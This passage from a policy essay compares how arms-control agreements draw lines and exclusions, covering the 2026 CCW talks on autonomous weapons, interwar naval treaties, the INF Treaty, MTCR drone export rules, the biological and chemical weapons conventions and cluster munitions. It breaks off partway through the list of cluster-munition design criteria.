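States that own missile defences can point to these weapons' long record when they ask for an exclusion. The weapons are also easier to control than most newer systems. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) points out that their operators are usually on site, where they can notice changes and switch the weapon off, and that the weapons target simple objects such as shells and missiles in the sky. More recent weapons move around, cooperate in swarms and recognize more complicated targets.

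Those are reasons to regulate older defensive weapons lightly, which can be done without defining them as non-autonomous. Phalanx, for example, would already meet many of the conditions in the December draft. An exclusion for "defensive" systems would also create the same loophole as the Pentagon's exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

The group defined weapons by capability, which leaves no general exclusion for defence. However, the December draft expressly allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. Türkiye also stated for the record that the rules on human control do not preclude autonomous functions, including self-protection, within a mission that a person has authorized.

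### The November 2026 Review Conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference was the last realistic chance that year to start negotiating one within the convention. It met in Geneva from November 16 and ran past its planned end on November 20.

In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later more than 70 did. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan by Peru's ambassador, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, and reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution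 on the subject on October 29. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots) reports that 98 states supported binding rules midway through the conference.

CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the drafts through the final hours. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome agrees with the news agencies' reports.

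| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Later on Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate by consensus an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
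| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia had reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and neither was in the final text. The states gave themselves two years. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law of war can forbid and which ones states can regulate instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). His description outlines the two-tier approach, but the mandate no longer contained the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have made that approach part of it.

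The new mandate therefore commits states to work on an instrument by 2028 but leaves open whether it will be binding or prohibit anything. States can also revisit the definition, because paragraph 25 is open to change. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the agreement a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could view it less favorably.

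Countries that want binding rules could instead negotiate outside the CCW, where Russia would have no veto. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s after the CCW agreed only to restrict them. More than 160 countries joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could adopt the ICRC's definition and its proposed ban on targeting people, but it might not bind the countries that build most of these weapons.

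## Naval and missile agreements with lines drawn by size, launch platform and speed

States had argued over definitions with their own weapons in mind before the Geneva talks. In November 1921 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington to end a race to build battleships. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) explains that Britain and Japan could not afford the race after the First World War, and American voters disliked paying for it.

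The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922, limited each country's total tonnage of "capital ships", meaning battleships and battle cruisers. It allowed 525,000 tons each to the United States and Britain, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). A future warship other than an aircraft carrier counted as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. Each country could build as many ships as it liked within both of those limits.

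### How the cruiser limit became the standard design

The American delegation had also wanted to limit cruisers, and Fanning records that its naval experts hoped for twice as many as Japan. France resisted, and the quarrel became so heated that the negotiators gave up on limiting numbers or total tonnage, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog. They took the size limit from Britain's new Hawkins class, cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns. This carve-out was meant to keep existing ships legal, but the negotiators could instead have listed the Hawkins ships by name and set a lower limit for all other cruisers. The treaty made this kind of exception for the battle cruiser Hood, which Britain could keep at 41,200 tons although no new capital ship could exceed 35,000.

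Before the conference, most navies had been building smaller cruisers with 6-inch guns. Afterwards they built up to the limit. The five countries (counting Australia's ships with Britain's) laid down 59 cruisers with 8-inch guns under the treaty, and 53 of them were designed to displace 10,000 tons, an unusually clear case of bunching. As built, Italy's four Zara-class cruisers exceeded the limit by more than 1,000 tons each, and the treaty provided for no inspections.

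Not all naval officers wanted such ships. *Treaty Cruisers* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1931) argues that they were too slow to catch the fastest light cruisers and too weak to fight battleships. Navies felt they had to have them anyway because they were the most powerful ships allowed in their class and other navies had them, so a limit meant as a maximum became a target.

The high size limit hurt Britain most. Britain had avoided a cap on cruiser numbers and wanted 70 to police its empire, but Weapons and Warfare notes that it could not afford that many at the treaty size. A 1925 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, puts the cost of each new Kent-class cruiser at about £3 million, so 70 would have cost about £210 million. The same report predicted a new arms race "with cruisers taking the place of battleships".

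The treaty did restrain what it covered. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a wargame publisher's presentation, puts the capital ships to be scrapped at more than 1.6 million tons, and the U.S. Navy's history says that this met the politicians' goal of saving money. The cruiser limit may have helped too, since a 1927 article, also in Papers Past, argued that cruisers would have grown still larger without it.

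Britain, the United States and Japan tried and failed to extend the limits to cruisers at Geneva in 1927, which is also good evidence that the countries could not have agreed on cruiser numbers in 1922. Leaving those numbers out was probably necessary to get a deal on battleships. Setting the limit at 10,000 tons was a separate choice and much harder to defend.

### The London Treaty of 1930

The three largest naval powers finally capped cruisers in London in 1930, when the Depression had made savings urgent. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, divided cruisers by gun size. It limited both the number and total tonnage of cruisers with a gun larger than 6.1 inches, soon known as heavy cruisers, but only the total tonnage of light cruisers.

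| | Heavy cruisers allowed | Heavy cruiser tonnage | Average per heavy cruiser | Light cruiser tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 10,000 | 143,500 |
| British Commonwealth | 15 | 146,800 | 9,790 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 9,030 | 100,450 |

The averages show how much the Washington limit had shaped these fleets. The American tonnage allowance was exactly enough for every heavy cruiser to be the maximum permitted size.

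The new treaty closed the gap in heavy cruisers, but a light cruiser could still displace 10,000 tons, as Naval Gazing (2019) points out. Japan, which had used up its heavy cruiser allowance, designed the four ships of the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each and declared them at 8,500 tons. They were heavier than declared, and their hulls were still too weak and had to be strengthened. The designers had also planned for the gun turrets to be exchanged for larger ones. After the treaty expired at the end of 1936, Japan refitted all four ships with ten 8-inch guns each. It also put 8-inch guns on two more cruisers that it had begun as light ones. By 1940 it had 18 heavy cruisers, where the treaty had allowed 12.

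The United States answered with the Brooklyn class and two near-sisters, nine ships in all, each with fifteen 6-inch guns. Gun size was a poor measure of a cruiser's power. The Naval Institute article estimated that a 6-inch gun could fire two to three times as fast as an 8-inch one. If a shell's weight rises with the cube of its diameter, a 6-inch shell weighs about 42% as much as an 8-inch shell. Fifteen 6-inch guns could then fire 1.4 to 2.1 times as much shell weight per minute as the nine 8-inch guns of an American heavy cruiser. The 8-inch guns still had longer range and pierced armor better, so the line between the classes reflected a real difference in power, but a smaller one than the treaty implied.

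Article 8 created a second gap by exempting surface warships of 600 tons or less from all limits, whatever their weapons or speed. Ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were also exempt, but only if they carried no torpedoes, had no more than four guns above 3 inches, and could not exceed 20 knots. The parties had to report the size and guns of each new ship to one another within a month of starting and finishing it, but this duty did not cover exempt ships either.

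Japan used the exemption to build small destroyers that it called torpedo boats. Each Chidori-class boat had a declared displacement of 535 tons, a speed of 30 knots, four torpedo tubes and three 5-inch guns. It carried half as many guns as Japan's largest destroyers on less than a third of the displacement. Japan built four and planned 16 more, which would have brought the total to 10,700 tons, equal to about a tenth of its destroyer allowance.

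So many weapons on so small a hull made the boats top-heavy. On March 12, 1934, the Tomozuru, one of the boats, capsized in a storm, killing about 100 of its crew. The navy had to rebuild the others with lighter guns and added ballast, which brought them well over 600 tons. It replaced the planned 16 with a safer design. France and Italy also built dozens of torpedo boats of roughly this size in the 1930s, but the exemption explains those boats less well because neither country had accepted the treaty's limits on destroyers.

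The London negotiators dealt better with aircraft carriers. The Washington definition covered only carriers above 10,000 tons, and in 1929 Japan began building the Ryujo at a planned 8,000 tons so that the ship would not count toward Japan's carrier limit. The 1930 treaty redefined a carrier as a ship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement", so designers could no longer avoid the limit by making a ship smaller. The Ryujo was the only ship for which Japan had used the exemption by then.

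### Ground-launched missiles under the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union drew its line by launch platform. Both countries had to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and never build more. The ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

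The treaty left those out partly because the crisis behind it was about land-based missiles. The Soviet Union had aimed mobile SS-20 missiles at Western Europe, and the United States had responded by stationing Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles there. Separate talks on long-range bombers covered air-launched cruise missiles. The US Navy did not want to give up its Tomahawk cruise missiles, and inspectors would have struggled to count them, since nuclear and conventional versions looked alike and many were inside submarines.

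A narrow agreement was also easier to reach. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union were still discussing a limit of 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. According to Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021), the Soviet Union announced in February 1987 that it would accept an INF agreement separate from the disputes over other weapons. The two governments signed the treaty that December. A demand to include every ship and bomber could easily have delayed it for years.

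By 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, with inspectors from each country monitoring the other. But the treaty allowed them to keep the nuclear warheads and reuse them on systems it did not control, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Both countries went on building missiles of the same range for ships and aircraft. The American ground-launched cruise missile was a version of the Navy's Tomahawk. The United States scrapped the ground-launched missile but kept buying Tomahawks, and it fired 288 of them in the 1991 Gulf War. Russia could not legally have fired its Kalibr cruise missiles from trucks on the Caspian shore, but in October 2015 four small Russian warships in the Caspian Sea fired 26 of them at targets in Syria, about 1,500 km away.

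For cruise missiles, the launch platform makes little difference to how much warning the target gets. A missile flying at 880 km/h takes about 1 hour and 40 minutes to cover 1,500 km, whether it is launched from land or sea. A Pershing II ballistic missile could cover a similar distance in roughly ten minutes, so the argument that missiles should be removed because they left no time to react applied mainly to ballistic missiles.

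But ships and aircraft were not perfect substitutes for trucks, which are cheaper and easier to hide. The best evidence is that the US State Department found every year from 2014 to 2018 that Russia was violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. If Kalibrs at sea had met all of Russia's needs, Russia would have had little reason to risk breaking the treaty. So the ban was still a constraint nearly 30 years later, even with its exclusions.

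The treaty also bound only its two parties (and the Soviet Union's successors), so China was free to build a large force of the banned missiles. The Trump administration gave this as another reason for leaving, according to doc.surf's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The United States withdrew on August 2, 2019, and sixteen days later it fired a version of the Tomahawk from a land-based launcher. Russia announced in August 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

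### Whether an armed drone was a cruise missile

While the United States was accusing Russia of violations, Russia made several accusations of its own, including that American armed drones such as the Reaper were banned cruise missiles. Russia based this claim on the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*: "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that uses aerodynamic lift to stay in the air over most of its flight. The ban covered such a vehicle if it was launched from the ground, delivered a weapon and had a range the treaty prohibited.

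A Reaper has no pilot on board, has its own engine, flies on wings, takes off from a runway, carries missiles and bombs, and can travel more than 500 km, so Russia's argument was plausible based on the treaty's wording alone. The negotiators wrote a broad definition before armed drones of this kind existed, and they had no reason to specify that the vehicle must destroy itself or fail to return.

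The United States replied that the treaty covered missiles, which fly one way, while a drone is a reusable aircraft that returns. This reading fits the treaty's purpose better. Russia was also developing armed drones, which its own reading would have prohibited. A few more words in the treaty could have prevented the argument. In START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the definition begins "a missile that is an unmanned, self-propelled weapon-delivery vehicle", according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, and a returning aircraft is hard to describe as a missile.

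### The 300 km and 500 kg line

In the dispute with Russia, the United States insisted that a Reaper was not a missile, but it had accepted export rules that treated the Reaper much like one. These rules come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States and six other countries set it up in 1987.

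The strictest rules apply to Category I, which includes any complete missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members should have "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever the buyer's purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). They have more discretion over Category II exports, which include smaller drones with a range of at least 300 km. The founders chose 500 kg as the rough weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 km as the distance a missile would need to travel to matter in a regional war.

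Manufacturers designed products to fit just under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) thresholds of 300 km in range and 500 kg in payload, as chip designers later did with export limits on computing power. Russia's Iskander-E, the export version of a longer-range ballistic missile, has an advertised range of 280 km and a 480 kg warhead. India and Russia gave their BrahMos cruise missile an official range of 290 km, then extended the range after India joined the MTCR in 2016. The Wing Loong II drone carries 480 kg and is made by China, which is not a member but promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines.

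The line caught large drones because it is based on how much a vehicle can carry and how far. A Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg, and the rules measure a drone's range as a one-way flight, even if it is meant to return. That makes sense if the fear is that someone will load a drone with a warhead and crash it into a city. The Congressional Research Service notes that experts have worried about such conversions for at least 25 years, but RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk.

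The MTCR has always excluded aircraft with pilots. An F-16 fighter can carry a nuclear bomb, but the regime does not cover its sale. A slower drone with a smaller payload could therefore face a stricter rule than the fighter.

### The carve-out for drones slower than 800 km/h

In 2017, the United States began asking the other members to relax the rules for drones. Its March 2018 proposal would have moved drones below a certain speed into Category II without reclassifying cruise missiles. After two years of revisions without agreement, the Trump administration acted alone. On July 24, 2020, it announced that it would treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones as Category II if they could not exceed 800 km/h. The change covered the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. The Biden administration kept the policy.

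Speed is a reasonable way to separate these drones from a Tomahawk, which flies at about 880 km/h. Slow aircraft are easier to shoot down, so a government that wanted to deliver a nuclear weapon would probably choose something else. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, an essay defending the decision, argues that many drones technically meet the regime's definition but pose no threat of nuclear delivery.

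Officials also cited foreign competition. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, quotes a White House statement that outdated standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime and left allies with inferior equipment. The United States had refused to sell large armed drones to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and both had bought Chinese ones. In those cases, American companies lost sales and the refusal did not keep armed drones out of the region.

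Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a think tank, replied that the decision would let other countries ignore international restraints. The MTCR depends on voluntary compliance, so a member that reinterprets the guidelines on its own invites others to do the same. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could help justify relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles.

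Senator Bob Menendez objected that the United States would export more deadly weapons to human rights abusers. His concern was serious, given the civilian deaths from Saudi and Emirati air strikes in Yemen, but the MTCR was never meant to address it. The old line had restrained such sales almost by accident, because it covered more than its purpose required. A human rights test would fit better in the general law on arms exports, which also covers fighters and bombs.

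Slow drones can also do great damage without nuclear weapons. Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has used in large numbers against Ukrainian cities, flies at only about 185 km/h and carries roughly 50 kg of explosive. Its payload is far too small for Category I, which was designed around nuclear warheads and does little to control cheap drones that are dangerous in swarms.

### The 2025 reinterpretation

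American companies next wanted to sell jet-powered drones built to fly alongside fighters, such as the XQ-58A Valkyrie. These can exceed the 800 km/h limit, so the 2020 policy did not make them easier to export. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration allowed more case-by-case review of Category I exports to certain partners with strong export controls, according to CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*.

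On September 15, 2025, the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that an American official told Reuters the aim was for the United States to become "the premier drone provider" and stop losing the market to Turkey and China. This gave drones much the same treatment as crewed aircraft, which the MTCR excludes, so a drone's speed no longer decided whether the presumption of denial applied.

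CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* describes this as one of several modest changes and argues for more radical reform, on the grounds that selling capable missiles and drones to allies helps American security. Critics of the 2020 decision could fairly say it set the precedent they had feared, because a narrow exception for slow drones had led within about five years to a much wider one.

Drones that escape the presumption of denial still face other controls. American law requires officials to consider whether an arms export would contribute to an arms race or help spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Buyers need permission to transfer the drones, and American officials check how buyers use them. The MTCR still calls for governments to deny an export, even of an unlisted item, if they judge that the buyer intends to use it to deliver such weapons. The National Law Review notes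 that the 2025 policy did not change the list of controlled military equipment. These controls address the danger of nuclear delivery, so the carve-out has not created a complete regulatory gap. But they rely on judgments about each buyer, and a government eager to sell may make those judgments leniently.

Even so, the MTCR has probably slowed the spread of missiles. Kimball calls it a key part of efforts to keep missile technology from countries such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Iran and North Korea still built large missile forces, though perhaps more slowly and at greater cost.

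### What the export figures show

The effect of the two American decisions on sales is hard to measure. Before the first, the United States had exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the regime. In November 2020, less than four months after that decision, the State Department notified Congress of a plan to sell up to 18 MQ-9Bs, a newer variant of the Reaper, to the United Arab Emirates, but the deal stalled. In March 2025 the department approved the sale of eight to Qatar, which, like the Emirates, is not a member. The second decision could allow a much larger sale to Saudi Arabia, which Reuters reported had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s.

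By July 2026 the manufacturer, General Atomics, had signed $12 billion in deals for the MQ-9B, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. Some buyers were close allies that could probably have bought the drone under the old rules, so the total can't be credited to the policy.

Stohl had also predicted in 2020 that the change would win little business, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that Category I did not restrict. Turkey's export success supports her prediction. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) cites data that put Turkey first among drone exporters, ahead of China and the United States. Turkey belongs to the MTCR, but its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kg, so the strictest rule didn't apply to it.

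Newer figures give a different ranking. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*, uses data from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, to report that the United States and Iran account for 86% of military drone exports. These figures are weak evidence about the carve-out, because as of September 2025 the United States had not been supplying Ukraine with large drones, for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

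Washington has since relaxed its rules for smaller drones too. Until recently, a drone that could fly for as little as 30 minutes might need a license under separate national security controls. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department raised that threshold to three hours in August 2026 and stopped using the ability to fly in gusty wind as a test. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) explains that hobbyists can now get technology that once belonged to specialized manufacturers. Controls on military buyers and uses remain.

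## Biological, chemical and cluster munition treaties with exceptions for purpose and design

The founders of the missile regime could set limits on range and payload because both are fairly easy to measure. No such measurement separates a germ weapon from a vaccine laboratory's stock of the same germ, so the treaties on biological and chemical weapons make exceptions for particular purposes. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs, makes its most disputed exception for a particular design.

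### Biological agents held for peaceful purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty supplements the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited only the use of such weapons. The convention also forbids countries to develop, make or keep biological weapons.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in the text published by National Academies Press, covers biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. This is a general purpose criterion, which covers everything of a kind unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose. It applies to organisms unknown in 1972, and a government can't escape it by slightly altering an organism. But the same organism can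 be legal or illegal depending on why someone holds it.

Applying the test means comparing what a laboratory holds with what its stated work requires. A team testing a vaccine can justify a few vials of the germ that causes the disease, but would struggle to justify many times more than its experiments could use. This comparison is difficult to make because the convention set up no inspectorate. Members can consult one another about a suspicion or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In the late 1980s they also agreed to exchange annual declarations about their laboratories and defense programs, but many don't submit one and nobody checks those that arrive.

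The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that developed biological weapons but also made medicines and vaccines. The medical work gave its institutes an innocent reason to employ microbiologists, grow dangerous organisms and own production equipment. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the outbreak under the convention's consultation clause, but the convention gave it no right to inspect the site.

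The cover lasted until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw facilities that seemed much too large for the defensive research their hosts described. So the test of type and quantity worked once experts got inside. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, and Russia agreed to further visits. But the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and outsiders never entered the main military laboratories.

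The American dispute was about work that was probably defensive. On September 4, 2001, the New York Times disclosed three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had built a small production plant from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention, and had run it with harmless microbes. It also planned to recreate a modified germ that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

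Officials argued that the country couldn't prepare for an attack without understanding the weapons, and that the convention allows protective work. That argument is good for the production plant, given what it made and how little, but weaker for the bomblet, because the exception for protective purposes is in the paragraph of Article I on agents. A separate paragraph bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to spread germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for defense. The government could reply that its model lacked parts a working bomb would need and that nobody had designed it for hostile use. Critics, including former American officials, answered that a copy of a weapon has the same design as the original, whoever builds it.

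Secrecy made the dispute worse, because the United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations. That July, it had also rejected a draft agreement on inspections after more than six years of talks. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Rolling Text of a Protocol to the Convention* is an earlier draft of that agreement. The Bush administration argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing biodefense work and trade secrets. It had a point, because a small illegal project is easy to hide and a legal one can look suspicious. But without inspections, other countries had only the United States' word that the bomblet was for defense, and the United States would probably not have accepted the same explanation from Russia.

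The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* describes this blurring of defensive and offensive research as a disadvantage of a test based on intent. The blurring also helps governments make false accusations. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-funded public health laboratories in Ukraine were part of a weapons program. UN officials said they knew of no such program, and only China joined Russia in voting for a Security Council investigation. The convention has no inspectorate that could have visited the laboratories and cleared them. Members are due to review the convention again in 2027, according to the leaflet *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022).

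### Chemicals that are prohibited and chemicals that inspectors monitor

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, combines a general purpose criterion with lists and inspections. Its definition of a chemical weapon, published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty), includes any toxic chemical unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. There are four groups of permitted purposes:

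- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, "including domestic riot control".

Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine much of the monitoring. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that negotiators chose the chemicals for their toxicity, their history as weapons and their commercial usefulness. A country must declare facilities that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. The OPCW can inspect these facilities, as well as some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The ban also applies to unlisted toxic chemicals, because its definition covers all toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production".

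The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but they were on none of the convention's lists when someone used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attack still broke the convention. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1, the most restrictive list. Russia objected until the other members accepted its alternative proposal to add further chemicals, according to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The members approved the first additions to the treaty's lists in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020.

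Kimball's headline makes the common mistake of calling the newly listed chemicals "banned". Chemistry World had to correct its own headline a few days after the vote, because members may still make very small quantities for protective and medical research under strict supervision. The listing changed how the chemicals are monitored. The toxicologist Alastair Hay told the magazine that inspectors track Schedule 1 chemicals "down to milligram quantities". The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) covers the resulting declarations and inspections.

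| Chemical | Illegal as a weapon? | On the lists? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin | Yes | Yes, from the start |
| Novichoks added in 2019 | Yes, before and after listing | Only since June 2020 |
| Chlorine | Yes | No, because industry uses so much of it |
| Tear gas | Yes, as a method of warfare | No, but countries must declare the types they hold for riot control |

Before 2020, a government could therefore have kept a secret, illegal stock of Novichoks without falsifying its declarations about listed chemicals. Another treaty member could have demanded a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, even for an unlisted chemical, but no country has ever used that power.

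A list of chemicals can also become outdated. In August 2020, two months after the additions took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was closely related to the newly listed ones but not on the lists. If the convention banned only listed chemicals, Russia could have argued that the agent was legal. But the convention also covers unlisted chemicals, so the dispute was about the facts. Forty-five countries sent Russia formal questions, and the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report* says Russia did not answer them in substance.

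Another drawback of lists is that publishing one draws attention to the chemicals on it. Governments knew about Novichoks from the 1990s but avoided discussing them at the OPCW, partly for fear of spreading the knowledge. The general purpose criterion made that silence less dangerous. Some proposals for AI law now borrow the idea of such a criterion.

### The law-enforcement exception

Police in many countries use tear gas, so the negotiators allowed toxic chemicals for law enforcement but banned riot-control agents as a method of warfare. They defined a riot-control agent as a chemical not listed in the treaty's schedules whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends, but did not define "law enforcement".

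In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theater. After three days, Russian security forces pumped an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system into the building and stormed it. The operation left 129 hostages dead, according to a US State Department statement quoted by LatestLY, an Indian news site. Most died from the effects of the chemical, and rescuers had too few ambulances and too little information to treat them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue poorly, but not by deciding to use the gas.

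The chemical's legality under the convention depended on the word "including". If law enforcement includes riot control, it presumably covers something else too, and Russia could say that ending a siege was an obvious example. On a narrower reading, police may use only riot-control agents against people, a rule that Germany and Switzerland adopted in their own laws. This reading is safer but fits the wording less well, and it would prohibit execution by lethal injection, which the United States practices.

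The broad reading worried governments because an army could also use a stock of such chemicals held for the police. The State Department said that some countries were using the exemption to hide offensive work, and the *Condition 10(C) Report* names Russia and Iran. Russia was also suspicious of the United States. Its *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) points to earlier American research on drugs that might calm or incapacitate people, but acknowledges that since 2013 the United States has denied developing or holding incapacitating chemicals.

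On December 1, 2021, the treaty's members voted to narrow the exception. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares their aerosolised use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision relies on a finding by the OPCW's scientific advisers that a drug doctors can use safely may have a very small safety margin as an aerosol. An aerosol spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and police need it to work fast. The advisers also concluded that these chemicals are not riot-control agents, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation.

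Russia's main objection was that the text named no chemicals, so any member could accuse another of breaking a rule with undefined terms. After the vote, Russia's envoy told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that about 10,000 such substances were in use in farming, pharmaceuticals and other fields. Iran (2021) had likewise complained of "major technical ambiguities and legal uncertainties". The concern about industry is weak, because the decision expressly does not affect other permitted purposes. The missing definition is a more serious problem, though a list would have encouraged police forces to look for similar chemicals that were not on it.

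Russia also argued that the change created new obligations and so required a formal amendment. That would have given Russia a veto, since a single vote against an amendment defeats it. Changes to the lists have an easier procedure, and the members adopted this "understanding" by an ordinary vote, which requires two-thirds of those voting. The result was 85 to 10, and Russia, whose conduct had prompted the change, voted against. The OPCW (2021) lists 52 co-sponsors, up from the 32 that Russia had counted in March. But 98 of the 193 members abstained or didn't vote, and Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that the ten opponents may not feel bound.

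The new limit also covers only aerosols, so it doesn't settle whether police may give such a chemical to one person in some other way. Tear gas remains legal, and the treaty's members have not agreed which devices police may use to deliver it. The *NGO Statement on Regulation of Law Enforcement Use* (2021) calls for them to agree, citing a launcher that fired tear gas and stun grenades at peaceful protesters in May 2021. Still, the decision ruled out the use that killed the hostages in Moscow, and under it, munitions specifically designed to release these aerosols count as chemical weapons.

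### Five design criteria for cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that releases smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Riordan (2014), in *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, describes two humanitarian objections: these weapons tend to strike civilians along with soldiers, and many submunitions fail to explode at first but kill people who find them later. Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah left up to 4 million submunitions in Lebanon, many of them unexploded. Norway then led governments into separate negotiations on a ban.

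Governments that wanted to keep some cluster munitions proposed allowing reliable ones, such as those with a failure rate below 1%. Opponents replied that tests poorly predict how the weapons perform in combat, where soldiers fire in haste and submunitions land in trees or soft soil. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) recounts that the ICRC agreed that negotiators should judge technical fixes by how they perform in actual use. The final treaty, adopted in Dublin in May 2008, sets no failure-rate threshold.

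Instead, the treaty bans munitions that release explosive submunitions of less than 20 kg each, and excludes those that have all five of these features:

1. The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
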